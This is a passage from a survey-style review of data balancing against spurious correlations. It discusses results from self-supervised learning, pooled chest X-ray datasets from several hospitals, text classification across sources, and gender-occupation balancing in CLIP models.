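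Two other results suggest that matching does something besides removing spurious correlations. First, SimCLR's accuracy rose on two tests with no deliberately planted correlation, from 51.1% to 62.9% on learning five new classes from five examples each and from 1.7% to 18.7% on reading words in photographs. Second, masked autoencoders gained almost as much as SimCLR on tests with planted correlations, rising from 15.1% to 24.9% on Colored MNIST and from 17.6% to 22.1% on the worst group of Waterbirds. As an earlier section explained, independence within each batch cannot account for gains in this kind of model.

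One set of results appears to have two rows swapped. With 200 epochs of training and labels for 1% of ImageNet, matching as reported lowers BYOL from 54.8% to 46.5% and raises a method called MoCo from 43.8% to 57.4%. Swapping the two matched scores gives gains of 2.6 points for BYOL and 2.7 for MoCo, in line with the other experiments.

### Pooling X-rays from two hospitals

Developers who combine data from several hospitals usually know where each image came from, so they can balance this nuisance variable without estimating it. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied four public collections of chest X-rays, with 100,000 to 243,000 images each, and nine yes-or-no labels such as pneumonia. They trained one network on one hospital's images and another on the same images plus those of a second hospital. They tested each network on images from both hospitals and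 measured worst-group accuracy over the four combinations of hospital and label. The 12 ordered pairs of hospitals and nine labels gave 108 settings.

Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 settings, even though the test included images from that hospital. The likely cause is that disease rates differ between the hospitals. Edema (excess fluid in the lungs), for example, appears in 26% of the images in one collection and 1.2% in another. The hospital does not help predict the diagnosis within either collection, but it becomes a strong predictor when the two are pooled. In 37 of the 47 settings, accuracy rose on the combinations of hospital and diagnosis for which this predictor is right and fell on those for which it is wrong.

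The clue is also very easy to detect. A network correctly identified which of the four collections an image came from 73% of the time using only an 8-by-8-pixel patch from its centre. The features of networks trained to detect disease also distinguished hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals whose images were not in the training data.

Compton and colleagues balanced pairs of hospitals by discarding images from the one with the lower disease rate, usually images without the disease, until the rates were equal. This improved worst-group accuracy over pooling alone in 45 of the 47 settings where adding a hospital had done harm, but in 12 of those 45, training on a single hospital was still at least as good. Balancing reduced worst-group accuracy in 26 of the 61 settings where adding a hospital had helped.

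Lost data explains some of this harm. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the 243,000 images in one hospital's collection and 1.3% of the 113,000 in another's. Raising the second rate to 6.8% means discarding about 81% of the second collection. When Compton and colleagues kept the training set the same size, worst-group accuracy fell in 16% of settings instead of 27%. Balancing also helped more when the two rates were further apart, as one would expect if it removes a clue that is stronger when the gap is larger.

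This procedure makes label and hospital independent but leaves the classes very unequal. In the pneumonia example, about 93% of the images from each hospital still show no pneumonia, whereas full matching would make both classes equally common in each hospital. The difference could matter, because median worst-group accuracy was only 16% for pneumonia and 36% for an enlarged heart, as one might expect from networks that rarely predict a rare disease. The results are therefore better evidence about removing the link with the hospital than about the balanced distribution of Wang and colleagues.

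Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Features from the networks trained on this label identified the hospital 93% of the time, compared with 99% for the other labels. Compton and colleagues connect this to the theory of Puli and colleagues, in which balancing can fail when the input does not fully reveal the nuisance. The result fits the theory, but it involves only one label and a small difference.

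### Text from different sources

The same problem arises in text, because a hospital's abbreviations or a website's style can reveal where a document came from. In the experiments of Tan and colleagues, which an earlier section used to compare repeating and discarding data, the link between source and label was reversed in the test. The results differ considerably between tasks:

| Worst-group accuracy | Standard training | Repeating rare combinations | Discarding common ones |
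|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse in clinical notes | 83% | 87% | 87% |
| Death of hospital patients | 37% | 47% | 47% |
| Hate speech | 51% | 58% | 61% |

Resampling helped on all three tasks, but it improved drug abuse prediction only slightly, and its predictions of deaths were still worse than guessing. None of the 15 more complex methods had a higher average than resampling. The best of them was LISA, which averaged 62%. It mixes pairs of training examples and also uses a form of balanced sampling. CORAL averaged 58% and IRM 59%, barely above the 57% of standard training. CORAL also didn't help with reversed colours until Wang and colleagues combined it with matching, so making features similar across environments does not seem to replace balancing.

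Tan and colleagues then varied the correlation between source and label in the test data. Worst-group accuracy fell almost linearly as the correlation moved away from its value in training. (Their groups are probably broader than single combinations of label and source, for example all texts with one label, because accuracy on a single combination should not depend on how common it is.) Accuracy on data like the training data did not predict which training runs would do best after the correlation was reversed. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model at several strengths of correlation before using it.

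Resampling also helped when the nuisance was the sex of a patient, the race mentioned in a comment or the genre of a text. All these tests reduced the nuisance to two values. Tan and colleagues describe nuisances with many rare values, and continuous ones such as pollution levels, as unsolved problems. Balancing scores are meant to handle these cases, but the text experiments do not include any.

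### Images with captions

A CLIP model learns from images and their captions. It has an image network and a text network, trained to give similar outputs for an image and its own caption. A user can then classify images by describing the classes in words, so the labels are not fixed in advance. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 CLIP models on a billion image-caption pairs each to find out how balancing affects them.

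Their nuisance Z was perceived gender, and their labels were occupations. They measured the association in the data by the largest difference over all occupations y,

max_y | p(Y_y=1 | Z=1) − p(Y_y=1 | Z=0) |

where Y_y = 1 means that occupation y appears in the image or caption. Their algorithm reduces these differences and also brings the overall share of each gender close to a chosen target, removing about 10% of the examples in the process.

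Balancing reduced both the models' association of occupations with gender and their tendency to favour "man" or "woman" for images with no evidence of either. More training on the original data left that tendency unchanged and strengthened the association between occupations and gender.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tried removing the correlation between gender and related objects, such as computers and briefcases. A model might otherwise link pilots to men because cockpits look like machines, even if the training data showed as many female pilots as male ones. Removing these correlations too reduced the general preference further, but the associations with occupations were worse than when only occupations were balanced. The researchers suggest that the added constraints competed with those on occupations because the algorithm could not satisfy them all at once. Serrano and colleagues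 found a similar problem in text, where balancing single words made pairs of words less balanced.

Using balanced data for just the final 10% of training corrected most of the general preference, which depended mainly on the last data the model saw. The associations with occupations depended instead on how much of the training used balanced data, whether early or late. Brief fine-tuning on balanced data is therefore a poor remedy for a correlation between label and nuisance, at least in this kind of model.

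Balancing tended to improve image classification but could make the models worse at matching images to captions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues attribute this to a change in how many of the training examples involve people. The loss disappeared when they used SigLIP, a newer version of CLIP, and filtered out poorly matched captions. With these changes, balancing raised ImageNet accuracy from 77% to 77.5%, and the share of images with a correct caption among the model's top five from 86% to 87%.
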